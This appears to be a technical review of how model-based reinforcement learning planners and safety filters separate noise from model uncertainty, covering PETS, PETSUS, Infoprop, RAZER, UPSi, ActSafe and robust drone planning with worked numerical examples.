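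Ridderbusch, Ober-Blöbaum and Goulart (2022), in *The Past Does Matter*, also find that previous work on Gaussian process predictions wrongly assumed that successive states are independent, and they examine the consequences for continuous-time models.

Hewing and colleagues describe three ways to avoid the error:

- After each simulated step, treat the result as a new data point and update the Gaussian process before drawing the next step. This reproduces the exact distribution of trajectories, but its cost grows with the cube of the number of steps.
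- Draw one complete, approximate function at the start and use it throughout. The cost grows only in proportion to the number of steps, and ten basis functions were enough to match the exact simulations closely in their simple examples.
- Approximate the dynamics by straight lines around the mean path while keeping the covariance between steps. This was almost perfect for an unknown offset but made significant errors when the unknown quantity multiplied the state.

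The RWM-U code takes another shortcut with its ensemble, averaging the five networks' predictions and feeding that average to every network as the next input. In the car example, all five would start each step from the same place, so their disagreement would still be 0.02 after ten steps, when it should be 2.0.

Singh measured the effect on the released robot model by counting how often the true value lay within one standard deviation of the prediction, which should happen 68% of the time for a bell curve. At 100 steps, it happened 4.6% of the time. Letting each network continue from its own predictions raised this to 33%. Better propagation therefore removed only part of the error, at least for the one robot, gait and dataset tested.

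Keeping one network per particle also lets a planner separate the two kinds of uncertainty at any step. *Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning* (Radic Webster and Flach, 2021) used the variance of all the particles as its epistemic estimate and acknowledged that this does not fully exclude noise. Grouping the particles by network fixes this. The variance of the group averages then estimates the epistemic part, and the average variance within the groups estimates the aleatoric part. Depeweg and colleagues do the same with costs by drawing M sets of network weights, running N rollouts with each, and comparing the averages across the M sets.

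Small groups leave some noise in the epistemic estimate. With 20 particles and five networks, each group has four particles, and a quarter of the noise variance remains in each group's average. In the car example, the one-step epistemic estimate would average 0.028 instead of 0.02.

Chua and colleagues found that the choice of propagation method affected performance only slightly, and far less than the choice of model. However, they measured performance by reward. If the spread of the particles doubles, their average reward may hardly change, but a safety margin set at two standard deviations also doubles.

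### PETSUS

PETS models both kinds of uncertainty but ranks plans only by their average reward over the particles. *Mind the Uncertainty* (Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) extends it to PETSUS (PETS with "uncertainty separation"), which lets a planner penalize noise and seek out missing data separately.

PETSUS picks a new network for each particle at every step, so it cannot separate the two parts by grouping particles. For the aleatoric part, it averages the noise variances that the networks predict at the B particles' positions:

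aleatoric variance = (1/B) Σ_b σ²(x_b, u)

Here x_b is the state of particle b, u is the action, and each particle uses the network currently assigned to it. For the epistemic part, PETSUS propagates mean predictions beside the particles, without adding random draws. This keeps the scatter that noise causes among the particles out of the comparison between networks. With x̄ for the mean state and k for the network, the formula is

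epistemic variance = Var_k( μ_k(x̄, u) ) + Var_k( σ_k²(x̄, u) )

The first term is the usual variance of the means. The second is the variance of the predicted variances, which measures how much the networks disagree about the strength of the noise. Because the formula uses one mean state for all the networks, read literally it measures their disagreement about the next step, not how far their trajectories have diverged since the start of the plan.

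The sum also depends on the units. In the example, all five networks predict the same noise variance, so the second term is zero. Suppose instead that they predict 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 square metres. The variance of the means is still 0.02, and the variance of the variances is 0.0002, so disagreement about the noise contributes 1% of the total.

In centimetres, the first term becomes 200 and the second 20,000, so disagreement about the noise now makes up 99% of the total. This share changes only because the first term is in squared units and the second is in units to the fourth power. A planner that compares actions by this sum could therefore rank them differently in metres and in centimetres.

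Rescaling every output to a standard spread would at least set a consistent convention. For their experiments with learned models, Vlastelica and colleagues list settings that normalize the networks' inputs but not their outputs. Using mutual information would avoid the problem altogether, but it is harder to calculate.

### Fusing the networks and propagating only the noise

A newer method, Infoprop, removes model error from the rollout instead of carrying it along. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025), in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, borrow a technique for combining sensors whose errors may be correlated. It weights each network by its precision, which is one divided by its predicted noise variance. For M networks and one component of the state,

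σ̄² = 1 / ( (1/M) Σ_k 1/σ_k² )

μ̄ = σ̄² · (1/M) Σ_k μ_k/σ_k²

δ² = (1/M) Σ_k (μ_k − μ̄)²

The fused variance σ̄² estimates the noise, μ̄ is the fused mean, and δ² is the epistemic variance. In the original example, where the noise variances are equal, σ̄² is still 0.04, μ̄ is 1.0 and δ² is 0.02. If the noise variances instead run from 0.02 to 0.06 in the order listed, σ̄² falls to 0.034 and μ̄ moves to 1.01, because the networks that predict less noise get more weight.

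The method averages the networks' precisions instead of adding them, because the networks all model the same gusts and using more networks does not reduce the variation in the wind. Adding the precisions would suit five independent sensors, and would cut the noise variance from 0.04 to 0.008.

Each step of the rollout then has three parts. The method first draws a next state ŝ from a randomly chosen network, as in PETS. It then pulls ŝ towards the fused mean by a factor K, and finally adds fresh noise:

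K = σ̄² / (σ̄² + δ²)

next state = μ̄ + K(ŝ − μ̄) + noise with variance (1 − K)σ̄²

In the example, K = 0.04 / 0.06, or two thirds. If a network's draw puts the car at 1.3 metres, the method moves it to 1.2 and adds noise with a variance of 0.013. Over many draws, the resulting states have a variance of 0.04, which no longer includes the spread from disagreement.

Drawing directly from the fused distribution would produce the same scatter, but starting from ŝ also gives a leftover variance, (1 − K)σ̄², that measures how much model error has blurred the result. This variance is zero when the networks agree perfectly. Infoprop converts it to entropy and ends the rollout when the entropy of a single step exceeds the 99th percentile for the training data, or when the running total passes a second limit.

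The rollout methods give very different spreads for the same five networks:

| Rollout method | Variance after 1 step (m²) | Variance after 10 steps (m²) | What the spread represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one network throughout | 0.06 | 2.4 | The planner's whole uncertainty about where the car will be |
| Draw a new network at every step | 0.06 | 0.6 | A mixture in which model error behaves like noise |
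| Fuse the networks and propagate only noise | 0.04 | 0.4 | The scatter between repeated runs of the real car, if the fused model is accurate |

Hewing and colleagues object that fresh draws at every step make the predicted spread too small, while Frauenknecht and colleagues object that they make it too large. Both can be right, because Hewing and colleagues compare the prediction with the spread from everything the planner does not know, and Frauenknecht and colleagues compare it with the spread from the real system's randomness alone. In the example, fresh draws give a spread of 0.6, which is too small by the first comparison (2.4) and too large by the second (0.4).

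Frauenknecht and colleagues first tested Infoprop on a simulated random walk, where the distribution of 100-step rollouts was close to the true one and only slightly too wide. In simulated robot tasks, they used the rollouts as training data for a separate controller, not to plan directly. On a one-legged hopping robot, the method allowed rollouts of up to 100 steps, compared with 10 or 11 for two earlier methods. Training became unstable on a simulated humanoid. They attribute this to the controller's learning algorithm because the rollout data still matched the real distribution. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) later used the same restricted rollouts.

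### When fusion fails

Infoprop assumes that the networks do not underestimate the noise and that their predictions have negligible bias. Both assumptions need to hold only where the stopping rules let the rollout continue. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fusion formulas and states that initializing the variance suitably can enforce the first assumption, and that the second typically holds if the networks have enough capacity.

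Precision weighting is especially sensitive to a network that underestimates the noise. Suppose the network with a mean of 1.2 metres predicts a noise variance of 0.0004 instead of 0.04, and the other four predictions don't change. The fused variance drops from 0.04 to 0.0019, and the fused mean rises from 1.0 to 1.19, almost the same as that one network's mean. Such an underestimate could come from the collapse of predicted variance that Chua and colleagues saw away from the training data, or from a training loss like the one in the RWM-U code.

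The valley road from the earlier example violates the second condition. The mean drift is 6 centimetres with good grip and 54 with poor grip, and the noise variance is 49 in both cases. If half the networks match each case, the fused mean is 30 and the standard deviation is 7. In the rollout, the car would drift about 30 centimetres, which would be very unusual on either surface, and would almost never drift 54.

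The stopping rule should catch this case. The leftover variance is about 45 square centimetres in the valley and less than 0.1 on the ridge, and three valley passes among ten thousand ridge passes would barely change a threshold that 99% of the data fall below. A planner that ignored the rule and used only the fused spread would set far too small a margin.

No threshold on disagreement can detect an error that all the networks share. If every network learned from gentle driving and predicts good grip everywhere, they may agree closely on a drift of 6 centimetres. K is then close to 1 and the rollout continues, even if the road is icy.

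## What happens when a planner avoids noise and seeks out missing data?

A planner that estimates noise and missing data separately can avoid one and seek out the other. *Risk-Averse Zero-Order Trajectory Optimization* (Vlastelica, Blaes et al., 2021) introduced RAZER, which penalizes plans that pass through noisy states and rewards those that pass through unfamiliar ones. The paper was presented at the Conference on Robot Learning and reissued in 2023 as *Mind the Uncertainty*. Both versions conclude that separating the two kinds of uncertainty is "essential to performing well" in uncertain and safety-critical control. RAZER outperformed its baseline, but the experiments don't establish whether the separation was the reason.

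### How RAZER scores a plan

RAZER is a form of MPC that searches for plans by repeated sampling. In one of the tasks below, it draws 128 random sequences of 30 actions, simulates each with the ensemble, keeps the 10 with the lowest cost, and draws the next batch from a bell curve fitted to those 10. After three rounds it carries out the first action of the best sequence. Each sequence needs a single score:

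total cost = task cost + noise penalty − epistemic bonus + safety penalty

The task cost is the average over the particles, as in PETS. The other three terms are sums over the planned steps t:

noise penalty = w_A Σ_t √(aleatoric variance at t)

epistemic bonus = w_E Σ_t √(epistemic variance at t)

safety penalty = w_S Σ_t [ P(breach at t) > δ ]

The engineer chooses the three weights and the risk limit δ. The square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise, so a step adds w_S to the cost only when its breach probability exceeds δ.

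PETSUS supplies the two variances. To calculate the breach probability, RAZER fits a bell curve to all the particles at each step and finds how much of the curve lies in the forbidden region. The curve uses the total spread because a breach does the same damage whatever caused it. Vlastelica and colleagues write in their appendix that separating the two variances is "neither required nor desirable" for this term.

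The two roads from the earlier example have equal task costs. With w_A and w_E both set to 1, the ridge scores about 25 above its task cost, almost entirely because of noise. The valley gets 7 added for noise and 24 subtracted for disagreement, so it scores 17 below its task cost. RAZER therefore sends the car through the valley. A penalty on the total standard deviation would add 25 to both scores.

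The safety term is the same for both roads, since they have the same mean and total variance. If the verge is 50 centimetres from the centre of the lane, the fitted bell curve gives a 21% chance of reaching it on either road. The actual chance in the valley is 36%, because the car drifts about 54 centimetres if the grip is poor. If the verge is 80 centimetres from the centre, the bell curve overstates the valley's risk instead.

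RAZER also measures noise in the car's state, so it would penalize a plan as much for a gust that only slowed the car as for one that pushed it sideways. Vlastelica and colleagues call this "perhaps the most questionable" place to use the state instead of the cost. They defend it by arguing that noisy states are usually hard to control, and that a measure based on cost would no longer apply when the task changed.

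### Four simulated tasks

In BridgeMaze, a cube must cross over lava from one platform to another. The longest of three bridges has walls, a shorter one has none, and random side winds blow across the shortest. PETS found a way across the unwalled bridge and kept using it, so it collected little data from anywhere else. RAZER with the epistemic bonus visited much more of the maze, and larger weights on the bonus led to wider coverage.

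Vlastelica and colleagues then gave both planners the same model, trained on data that RAZER had gathered with the bonus. PETS sometimes tried the windy bridge and reached the goal in 58% of 50 runs. With a noise penalty, RAZER's success rate rose to as much as 96%. The difference, 48 successes against 29, is too large to attribute to chance, although 96% is the best result from several settings. Very large penalties made the planner so cautious that the cube barely moved, and the reward fell.

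The second task used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with random disturbances whenever its forward speed exceeded 6. Both planners learned their models from scratch. Without the noise penalty, the robot accelerated into the noisy range, lost its balance and ended up slower. With the penalty, it earned higher rewards sooner. In a separate test with a virtual low ceiling, RAZER rarely broke the height limit, while PETS did so much more often, even though it received the same penalty for each predicted breach.

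In the third task, a robot arm had to carry a box across a table while noise loosened its grip over most of the distance. RAZER slid the box along the table and lifted it only after leaving the noisy zone. It dropped the box in fewer than 20% of runs, even with considerable noise.

Solo8, a small four-legged robot, had to stand up and lean towards two target points without touching a fragile object. With the safety term, it almost always avoided the object but tracked the targets slightly less accurately.

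### The missing comparison

PETS minimizes expected cost and has no separate term for the spread of outcomes, so RAZER's advantage might come from caution in general. Ruling this out would require a third planner that penalizes total uncertainty, with a weight tuned as carefully as RAZER's. Neither the paper nor its appendix includes such a run.

In three of the four tasks, a penalty on total uncertainty would probably have worked about as well. The BridgeMaze model had seen data from the whole maze, so its epistemic variance should have been small and the total almost equal to the noise. For the arm and Solo8, Vlastelica and colleagues planned with noisy copies of the true simulator instead of learned models, so there was no missing data to separate from the noise. The Solo8 noise was also equally strong everywhere, and the safety term that protected the object already used the total uncertainty.

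Only HalfCheetah combined a noise penalty with a model that was still learning. It is reasonable to guess that a penalty on total uncertainty might have slowed learning there by discouraging the robot from trying unfamiliar movements, but these results don't show whether it would have.

The gap may also be due to sampling. PETS detects the danger of the windy bridge only if one of its simulated particles falls off, whereas RAZER directly uses the noise predicted by the networks. More particles might have closed part of the gap for PETS, even without separating noise from missing data.

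### Two earlier tests against mixed uncertainty

Depeweg and colleagues had already compared separate penalties with a penalty on the total. They trained controllers from a fixed data log to minimize

expected cost + Σ_t √( β² · epistemic variance of the cost + γ² · aleatoric variance of the cost )

Setting β and γ equal penalizes the total standard deviation, and setting γ to zero penalizes only missing data. Missing data make a plan less attractive here, whereas RAZER gives a bonus for them. The penalty makes sense here because a controller that will never collect more data gains nothing from visiting unfamiliar states.

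The first test was the industrial benchmark, a public simulator inspired by real plants, in which the controller adjusts velocity, gain and shift. The log held 30,000 transitions. The controller that produced it had kept velocity and gain mostly between 40 and 60 on a scale of 0 to 100, leaving much of the range unexplored. A new controller trained without a risk penalty did badly, and its real costs diverged from the model's predictions from about the twentieth step.

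Penalizing only epistemic uncertainty gave the best trade-off between real cost and prediction error, and adding a penalty on noise made the results worse. An earlier version of the work, *Uncertainty Decomposition in Bayesian Neural Networks with Latent Variables* (Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2017), also found that penalizing epistemic uncertainty worked better than penalizing total uncertainty.

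The second test used a wind turbine simulator and a log of about 5,000 transitions. This time the best trade-offs came with γ at 7.5, which penalizes noise heavily. Depeweg and colleagues explain that a turbine's noisiest states are the ones where turbulence affects the cost most.

These results are better evidence for separation than RAZER's, because they include a comparison with total uncertainty and the best weights differed between the two systems. But the researchers present the costs only as curves, and one of the two measures, prediction error, is close to what the β term is designed to reduce, because the expected squared error in the predicted average cost equals the epistemic variance if the posterior is right. Equal weights are also a special case of the formula, so a search over both weights should always do at least as well. On a real plant, an engineer would have to choose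 γ without first trying every controller.

The weights are also only as useful as the estimates they multiply. *Mitigating the Effects of Non-Identifiability on Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) confirmed that this type of network, when trained with a common method, can fit its data well and still split the uncertainty inaccurately between noise and lack of data.

Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a way to separate noise from lack of data in an agent that has no dynamics model. The agent learns the distribution of total future reward for each action as quantiles, such as a low, a middle and a high value. Clements and colleagues train two networks and estimate noise as the covariance between their quantiles. The variance among one network's quantiles would be a simpler estimate, but with little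 data, errors in the quantiles inflate it. They estimate the epistemic part, which comes from lack of data, as half the average squared difference between the two networks' quantiles.

Suppose one network puts the three quantiles at 2, 4 and 6, and the other puts them all at 4. The variance within the first network is 2.7, which looks like noise. But the covariance between the networks is zero, because the second network's quantiles are all equal, and the epistemic estimate is 1.3.

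The test was a grid of two rows and five columns beside a cliff. The agent lost 1 point for each step and gained 10 for reaching the goal. The path along the ledge had an expected return of 4.8, but there was a 5% chance that wind would knock the agent off. The safe path always returned 4. Two agents explored using the same epistemic estimate and gave noise the same weight, but one estimated the noise with the single-network variance and the other with the covariance.

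Both agents learned to take the safe path, but over 30 training runs the one with the mixed estimate took longer to find it and fell more often in the meantime, apparently because unfamiliar but harmless actions looked noisy. The problem is tiny, but it compares a mixed penalty with a separated one and counts falls, which is closer to a safety result than the reward curves in most of this literature.

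### The noisy TV problem

The case for separation is stronger when a planner is looking for data. Researchers often give a learning agent an exploration bonus, an extra reward for visiting states it does not yet understand. The simplest version pays the agent for its model's prediction error:

expected squared error = (error in the predicted mean)² + noise variance

More data shrink only the first term. Suppose the valley road has poor grip, so the true mean drift is 54 centimetres but the model predicts 30. The expected squared error is (54 − 30)² + 49 = 625, the same as on the ridge. After a few informative passes, it drops to about 49 in the valley, but it stays at 625 on the ridge however often the car goes there. A car seeking this bonus would therefore end up driving on the ridge indefinitely without learning anything.

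Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after an imagined agent that cannot stop watching random static. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. His first remedy was to reward the agent when its prediction error fell, instead of rewarding the error itself.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested the television thought experiment in a simulated maze of nine rooms, where one of the agent's actions switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably after long training. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor model or missing sensor information can create the same trap in a world with no randomness, because the prediction errors they cause also persist.

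Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, put numbers on the problem with a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. Their method trains a second network to predict how large the error will remain after learning, and rewards only the excess over that level. After 35,000 steps, they measured each model's error on the half that it could learn:

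| What the agent was rewarded for | Final error, average of five runs |
|---|---|
| Raw prediction error | 7.11 |
| Visiting cells it had seldom visited | 5.59 |
| Fall in error after one training step | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Novelty of its position, judged by a network | 2.22 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus true noise | 1.74 |

A model that predicted "half black, half white" for every pixel would have an error of about 7.07, so the agent that sought out raw prediction error learned essentially nothing about the predictable half. Random moves did better than three of the bonuses, partly because the grid had no obstacles. The experiment compares mixed and separated uncertainty directly, but only for exploration. Nothing in the grid could harm the agent, and Bhaskara and Wang left out methods that need an ensemble.

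Depeweg and colleagues made a similar comparison for choosing training data. One problem simulated a canoeist on a turbulent river who is rewarded for getting close to a waterfall and returns to the start after going over it. A model that requested data where its epistemic uncertainty was highest reached a test log-likelihood of 1.18, compared with 0.57 for one that used total uncertainty. This means the first model gave new outcomes a probability density about 1.8 times as high, as a geometric average. It also had a clear advantage on a curve with uneven noise, but almost none on a curve with two branches, where total and epistemic uncertainty rose in the same places.

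Visit counts are a poor substitute for an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. In the river example, data were scarcest in one corner, but epistemic uncertainty was highest in another, next to the waterfall. There the canoeist either stays put or jumps back to the start, and learning that behaviour takes more data than learning how the canoeist moves in the calmer stretches.

Even with a correct epistemic bonus, an agent does not escape noise immediately. Hou, An and Du (2025) observe in *Beyond Noisy-TVs* that agents with bonuses based on uncertainty estimates waste many samples before they escape. Part of the reason is that, with a vague prior, the posterior variance of a mean is roughly the noise variance divided by the number of measurements. The ridge, with a noise variance of 625, therefore needs about 13 times as many passes as the valley, with a noise variance of 49, to reach the same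 uncertainty. Hou and colleagues instead reward the agent for improving its model, and report that it explored more of a simulated 3D maze and scored higher on Atari games with added noise.

How much the distraction matters depends on the task. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with a novelty bonus spent two to four times as long in a room with a noisy TV as an agent trained to reach goals. Yet adding the TV reduced the novelty-bonus agent's success rate by only about 11%, compared with 8% for the goal-trained agent.

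This makes it plausible that a bonus for total uncertainty would have kept the cube at the windy bridge in the RAZER experiment, as Vlastelica and colleagues argue, though they did not test this either. The more recent *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) also combines an epistemic bonus with a noise penalty, but it acknowledges that its test environments do not test active noise avoidance and leaves that for later work.

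### The objection to exploring on a real plant

An epistemic bonus draws a machine towards states where its model has the least data and makes its least reliable safety predictions. In simulation, a cube that falls into lava starts again, but Depeweg and colleagues note that operators of industrial systems such as turbines restrict exploration to avoid damage.

RAZER's safety term is meant to limit the bonus, but it takes its probabilities from the same networks. Vlastelica and colleagues warn that, with too little data, an agent might enter unsafe regions because it underestimates the uncertainty there. They suggest combining the bonus with the safety constraint when a controller moves from simulation to a real machine, but they tested the method only in simulation.

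The way the terms combine makes this worse. Suppose the risk limit δ is 5%, the predicted mean drift is 30 centimetres, and the car must not drift more than 80 centimetres. Assuming a bell curve, the probability of a breach stays below 5% until the total standard deviation reaches about 30 centimetres. Up to that point, the safety penalty is zero and each extra centimetre of disagreement increases the bonus, so other things being equal, the planner will favour plans whose calculated risk is just under 5%.

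If the true standard deviation is twice the calculated one, such a plan has about a 21% chance of a breach. An error of that size is realistic. In the earlier five-network example, changing networks at every step, as PETSUS does, halved the standard deviation after ten steps.

An engineer can limit the danger by using the bonus only while gathering data, in a simulator or under supervision, and removing it before normal operation. If the controller will learn nothing more, it is better to penalize missing data, as Depeweg and colleagues did. A controller that must keep learning during operation needs some other limit on where it may explore, one that holds even where the learned model is wrong.

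## How can a controller stay safe where its model lacks data?

One way to limit exploration is to allow only plans that stay where the model has enough data, and to keep a margin for noise inside the safety limits. In the earlier example of two roads, the car could drive along the ridge wherever the lane is wide enough for the gusts, but it would stay out of the valley until its model had more data on the grip.

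### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action that a controller proposes and changes it if it could lead to a breach of a safety limit. The controller itself can then be a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error and would otherwise make dangerous attempts. Predictive safety filters do the checking with MPC. At each step, the filter searches for a sequence of actions u₀, u₁, … that minimizes

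(a − u₀)²

where a is the proposed action. The predicted states must respect the safety limits, and the last one must lie in a terminal set, a group of states in which a known controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The machine carries out u₀, and the filter plans again. If the agent proposes a steering angle of 3 degrees and the largest angle with a safe continuation is 2 degrees, the car steers 2 degrees. An action that already has a safe continuation passes unchanged.

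*Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) used a Gaussian process to calculate confidence intervals for whole trajectories, without assuming that the model's errors are independent. The paper proved that its controller stays safe with high probability if the true dynamics are as regular as the Gaussian process assumes. Gaussian processes scale poorly to large datasets, so some later filters use probabilistic ensembles instead.

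*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such filter, XMPSC. Each network in the ensemble produces a tube, a region around the planned path that should contain the machine despite disturbances. The filter accepts a plan only if every tube stays within the limits and ends in the terminal set.

Disagreement between the networks therefore adds safety margin. In the earlier example, five networks predicted that a car would travel between 0.8 and 1.2 metres in the next second, each with a noise standard deviation of 0.2 metres. If each tube extends two standard deviations on either side of its mean, the five together cover 0.4 to 1.6 metres. A single network with a mean of 1.0 metres would cover only 0.6 to 1.4 metres.

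Frauenknecht and colleagues object that XMPSC does nothing to prevent model exploitation, in which the search favours plans the model is too optimistic about. Far from the data, the search may find a plan where every tube stays within the limits only because all five networks are wrong. Their filter, UPSi (Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filter), excludes any plan that goes that far from the data.

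### How UPSi checks a plan

UPSi uses the factor K from the earlier Infoprop method. K is the aleatoric share of the total variance, so it is close to 1 where the networks agree and close to 0 where their disagreement accounts for nearly all the variance. In the five-network example, the aleatoric variance was 0.04 and the epistemic variance was 0.02, so K was 0.67. When the state has several components, UPSi averages this share across them.

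UPSi puts a combination of state and action in its certain set if the share reaches a threshold. The experiments used thresholds of 0.9 for two tasks and 0.7 for a third, so a combination with a share of 0.67 would fail in all three. With the same noise, its epistemic variance would have to fall from 0.02 to 0.017 for it to pass at 0.7, and to 0.0044 for it to pass at 0.9. On the two roads, the share is above 0.99 for the ridge and 0.08 for the valley.

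Next, UPSi builds a tube around the planned path, using only the aleatoric variance. The tube starts as a single point, the measured state. At each step, UPSi moves the tube forward through the model and enlarges it by the largest disturbance the noise could produce, plus a bound on the error from approximating the dynamics as linear.

Suppose the networks now agree, the noise variance is still 0.04, and no disturbance exceeds two standard deviations, or 0.4 metres. If position errors carry over unchanged, the tube extends 0.4 metres either side of the path after one step and 4 metres after ten, because every disturbance could push the car the same way at full strength. If the plan accounts for feedback that removes half of the existing deviation at each step, the tube never extends more than 0.8 metres either side.

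A plan passes if the whole tube stays inside both the safety limits and the certain set, and ends in the terminal set. The certain set should grow as training adds data. UPSi also enlarges the terminal set by adding states from which it has already found a safe way back.

Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every state the machine can reach if the networks do not underestimate the noise and have negligible bias inside the certain set. The proof also requires bounded noise and known limits on how sharply the dynamics and the noise can change. Under further assumptions, a filter that has a safe plan at the start will always have one.

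### Drawbacks of a hard boundary

The certainty test does not account for how much harm an error would cause. If the valley road were ten metres wide, a drift of 54 centimetres would do no harm, but UPSi would still reject the plan because the networks disagree. A filter that added a margin for the lowest plausible grip would accept the plan.

The test also measures disagreement relative to noise. A threshold of 0.9 allows an epistemic standard deviation of 8.3 centimetres on the gusty ridge but only 2.3 centimetres in the sheltered valley, and the tube includes no margin for either. In a machine with almost no noise, even trivial disagreement fails the test. For example, if both standard deviations are 1 millimetre, the share is only 0.5, which is below the threshold.

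Averaging can hide a problem in one component. A drone's state in the experiments has 12 components. If 11 of them have a share of 0.98 and the last has a share of 0.05, the average is still just above 0.9, although the model has learned very little about the last one. An engineer could avoid this by testing each component separately.

### Tests on a pendulum, a cart and a drone

Frauenknecht and colleagues first tested the tube on Cartpole, a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained the networks on 30,000 runs, calculated a tube and simulated the system 100,000 times. The simulated paths stayed inside the tube throughout. The researchers supplied the formula's constants and assumed that the model was inside its certain set, so the result supports the tube formula but does not test the set's boundary.

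They then trained reinforcement learning agents behind the filter on three simulated tasks, with eight random seeds each:

- Pendulum had to swing upright without entering a forbidden range of angles.
- Cartpole had to move the cart 1 metre to the right while keeping the pole within 24 degrees of vertical.
- Drone had to climb from 0.5 to 1 metre without rolling or pitching more than 10 degrees.

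Agents with UPSi broke the limits less often during training than agents with XMPSC, especially on Cartpole and Drone, and performed their tasks about as well as unfiltered agents. The paper plots these violations as curves without giving totals, but it does count the training steps at which each filter found no acceptable plan. A backup plan may still keep the machine safe at those steps, so they are not necessarily violations.

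| Task | Steps with no acceptable plan, UPSi | Steps with no acceptable plan, XMPSC | Time per UPSi calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 11 (0.04%) | 142 (0.56%) | 0.04 to 0.10 seconds |
| Cartpole | 382 (0.75%) | 3,660 (7.15%) | 0.27 to 1.7 seconds |
| Drone | 430 (0.42%) | 664 (0.65%) | 10 to 26 seconds |

UPSi takes 10 seconds or more per step, which is far too slow to fly a real drone. It also intervened much more often than XMPSC. In evaluations of the trained Drone agents, UPSi changed 81% to 100% of their actions, depending on the seed, while XMPSC changed 0% to 39%.

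These results don't show how much of the improvement came from the certainty test, because the researchers did not run UPSi without it and the two filters also differ in their tubes and solvers. A filter that intervenes more often may be safer for that reason alone. The researchers also tuned UPSi on these tasks by grid search but used previously published settings for XMPSC.

### What the practical version gives up

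None of the proofs covers the version of UPSi that ran in the three tasks. It simplifies the method in several ways:

- It adds up variances from step to step, as if the disturbances were independent, and cuts off the resulting bell curve at a chosen probability. In the car example, a cut at two standard deviations gives a tube that extends 1.3 metres after ten steps instead of 4.
- It does not plan for feedback corrections.
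- It checks that the planned path stays in the certain set, but not that the rest of the tube does.
- It lets the solver break a constraint in return for a heavy penalty.
- It estimates the terminal set from earlier solutions.
- If it finds no plan, it follows the rest of the last accepted one. Once that runs out, it carries out the agent's own action unchecked.

A tube cut off at a lower probability can still allow a smaller chance of exceeding a limit if it extends more standard deviations in each dimension. The drone's tube covers 40% of the predicted distribution but extends 3.2 standard deviations in each of 12 dimensions. If the planned path runs as close to the roll limit as the filter allows, the calculated chance of exceeding that limit is below 0.1% at each step. The pendulum's tube covers 70% but extends 1.6 standard deviations, which allows a chance of about 6%.

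### Exploring inside the boundary

A safety filter can keep a machine safe but prevent it from learning. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) warns that such filters can lead to "arbitrarily bad exploration". UPSi, for example, passes any action that is safe enough, whether or not it would produce useful data. The certain set therefore grows in a useful direction only if the agent happens to go there.

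ActSafe looks for informative data but stays within a set of policies that it considers safe, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. It keeps every model whose predictions lie within a set number of standard deviations of the Gaussian process's mean. For each policy π, it takes the highest expected safety cost under any of these models:

P(π) = max_f J(π, f)

The expected cost of policy π if model f is correct, J(π, f), must not exceed a limit d. The engineer supplies a few policies that are known to be safe. A new policy is added to this set if it is similar enough to a safe one that the safe policy's worst-case cost, plus a bound on the difference between the two, is at most d.

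Suppose the limit is 0.05 breaches per trip and a safe policy averages 0.03 in the worst case. A new policy may add at most 0.02. If more data rule out the worst models and lower the safe policy's worst case to 0.01, a new policy may add up to 0.04, so the car can try bolder driving.

ActSafe picks the safe policy whose predicted path has the most epistemic uncertainty. This resembles RAZER's epistemic bonus, but in ActSafe the bonus cannot offset a breach of the safety limit. After a fixed number of episodes, ActSafe stops exploring and chooses the safe policy with the highest reward.

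As and colleagues prove that this procedure stays safe with high probability and finds a nearly optimal policy in a finite number of episodes. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, Gaussian noise and a well-calibrated model. They also report far fewer breaches on standard simulated benchmarks, including tasks with camera images, where they used a neural network version of the method. However, the safety limit applies to the average cost, so it includes no separate margin for noise. A policy can satisfy the limit even if it causes many breaches on a rare trip.

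### Planning for every plausible value

A controller can also enter regions where its model is uncertain if its plan works for every value the unknown quantity might have. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, consider a drone that flies in wind and whose mass is somewhere between 0.75 and 1.25 kilograms. Weather records can show how likely each gust is, but nothing indicates which masses are more likely. They therefore give the wind a probability distribution and the mass only a range.

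The method divides the possible positions and speeds into a grid of regions. For each action, it draws thousands of wind samples and, for each sample, computes a box containing the next states for all masses in the range. It then counts how many boxes lie entirely inside a given region and how many at least touch it.

Suppose 12,000 of 20,000 boxes lie inside the region and 16,000 touch it. The probability of reaching the region is then between about 60% and 80%, with a small allowance for sampling error. More wind samples would reduce that allowance, but only a narrower range of masses or a finer grid would close the gap between 60% and 80%.

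The method repeats this for every action and region, then finds the policy with the highest worst-case probability of reaching the goal safely. The policy has a guaranteed minimum probability of success for every mass in the range, at a confidence level the engineer chooses.

In a simulated test, the drone had to travel a set distance within 12 steps without exceeding a speed limit. Badings and colleagues compared their method with a version that assumed a mass of exactly 1 kilogram. When the true mass was at the edge of the range, the fixed-mass version's probability of success was lower than guaranteed for 6% of starting states, while the full method met its guarantee for all of them. The researchers had reduced the noise almost to zero to isolate the effect of the mass, so this test shows little about how well the method handles both kinds of uncertainty together.

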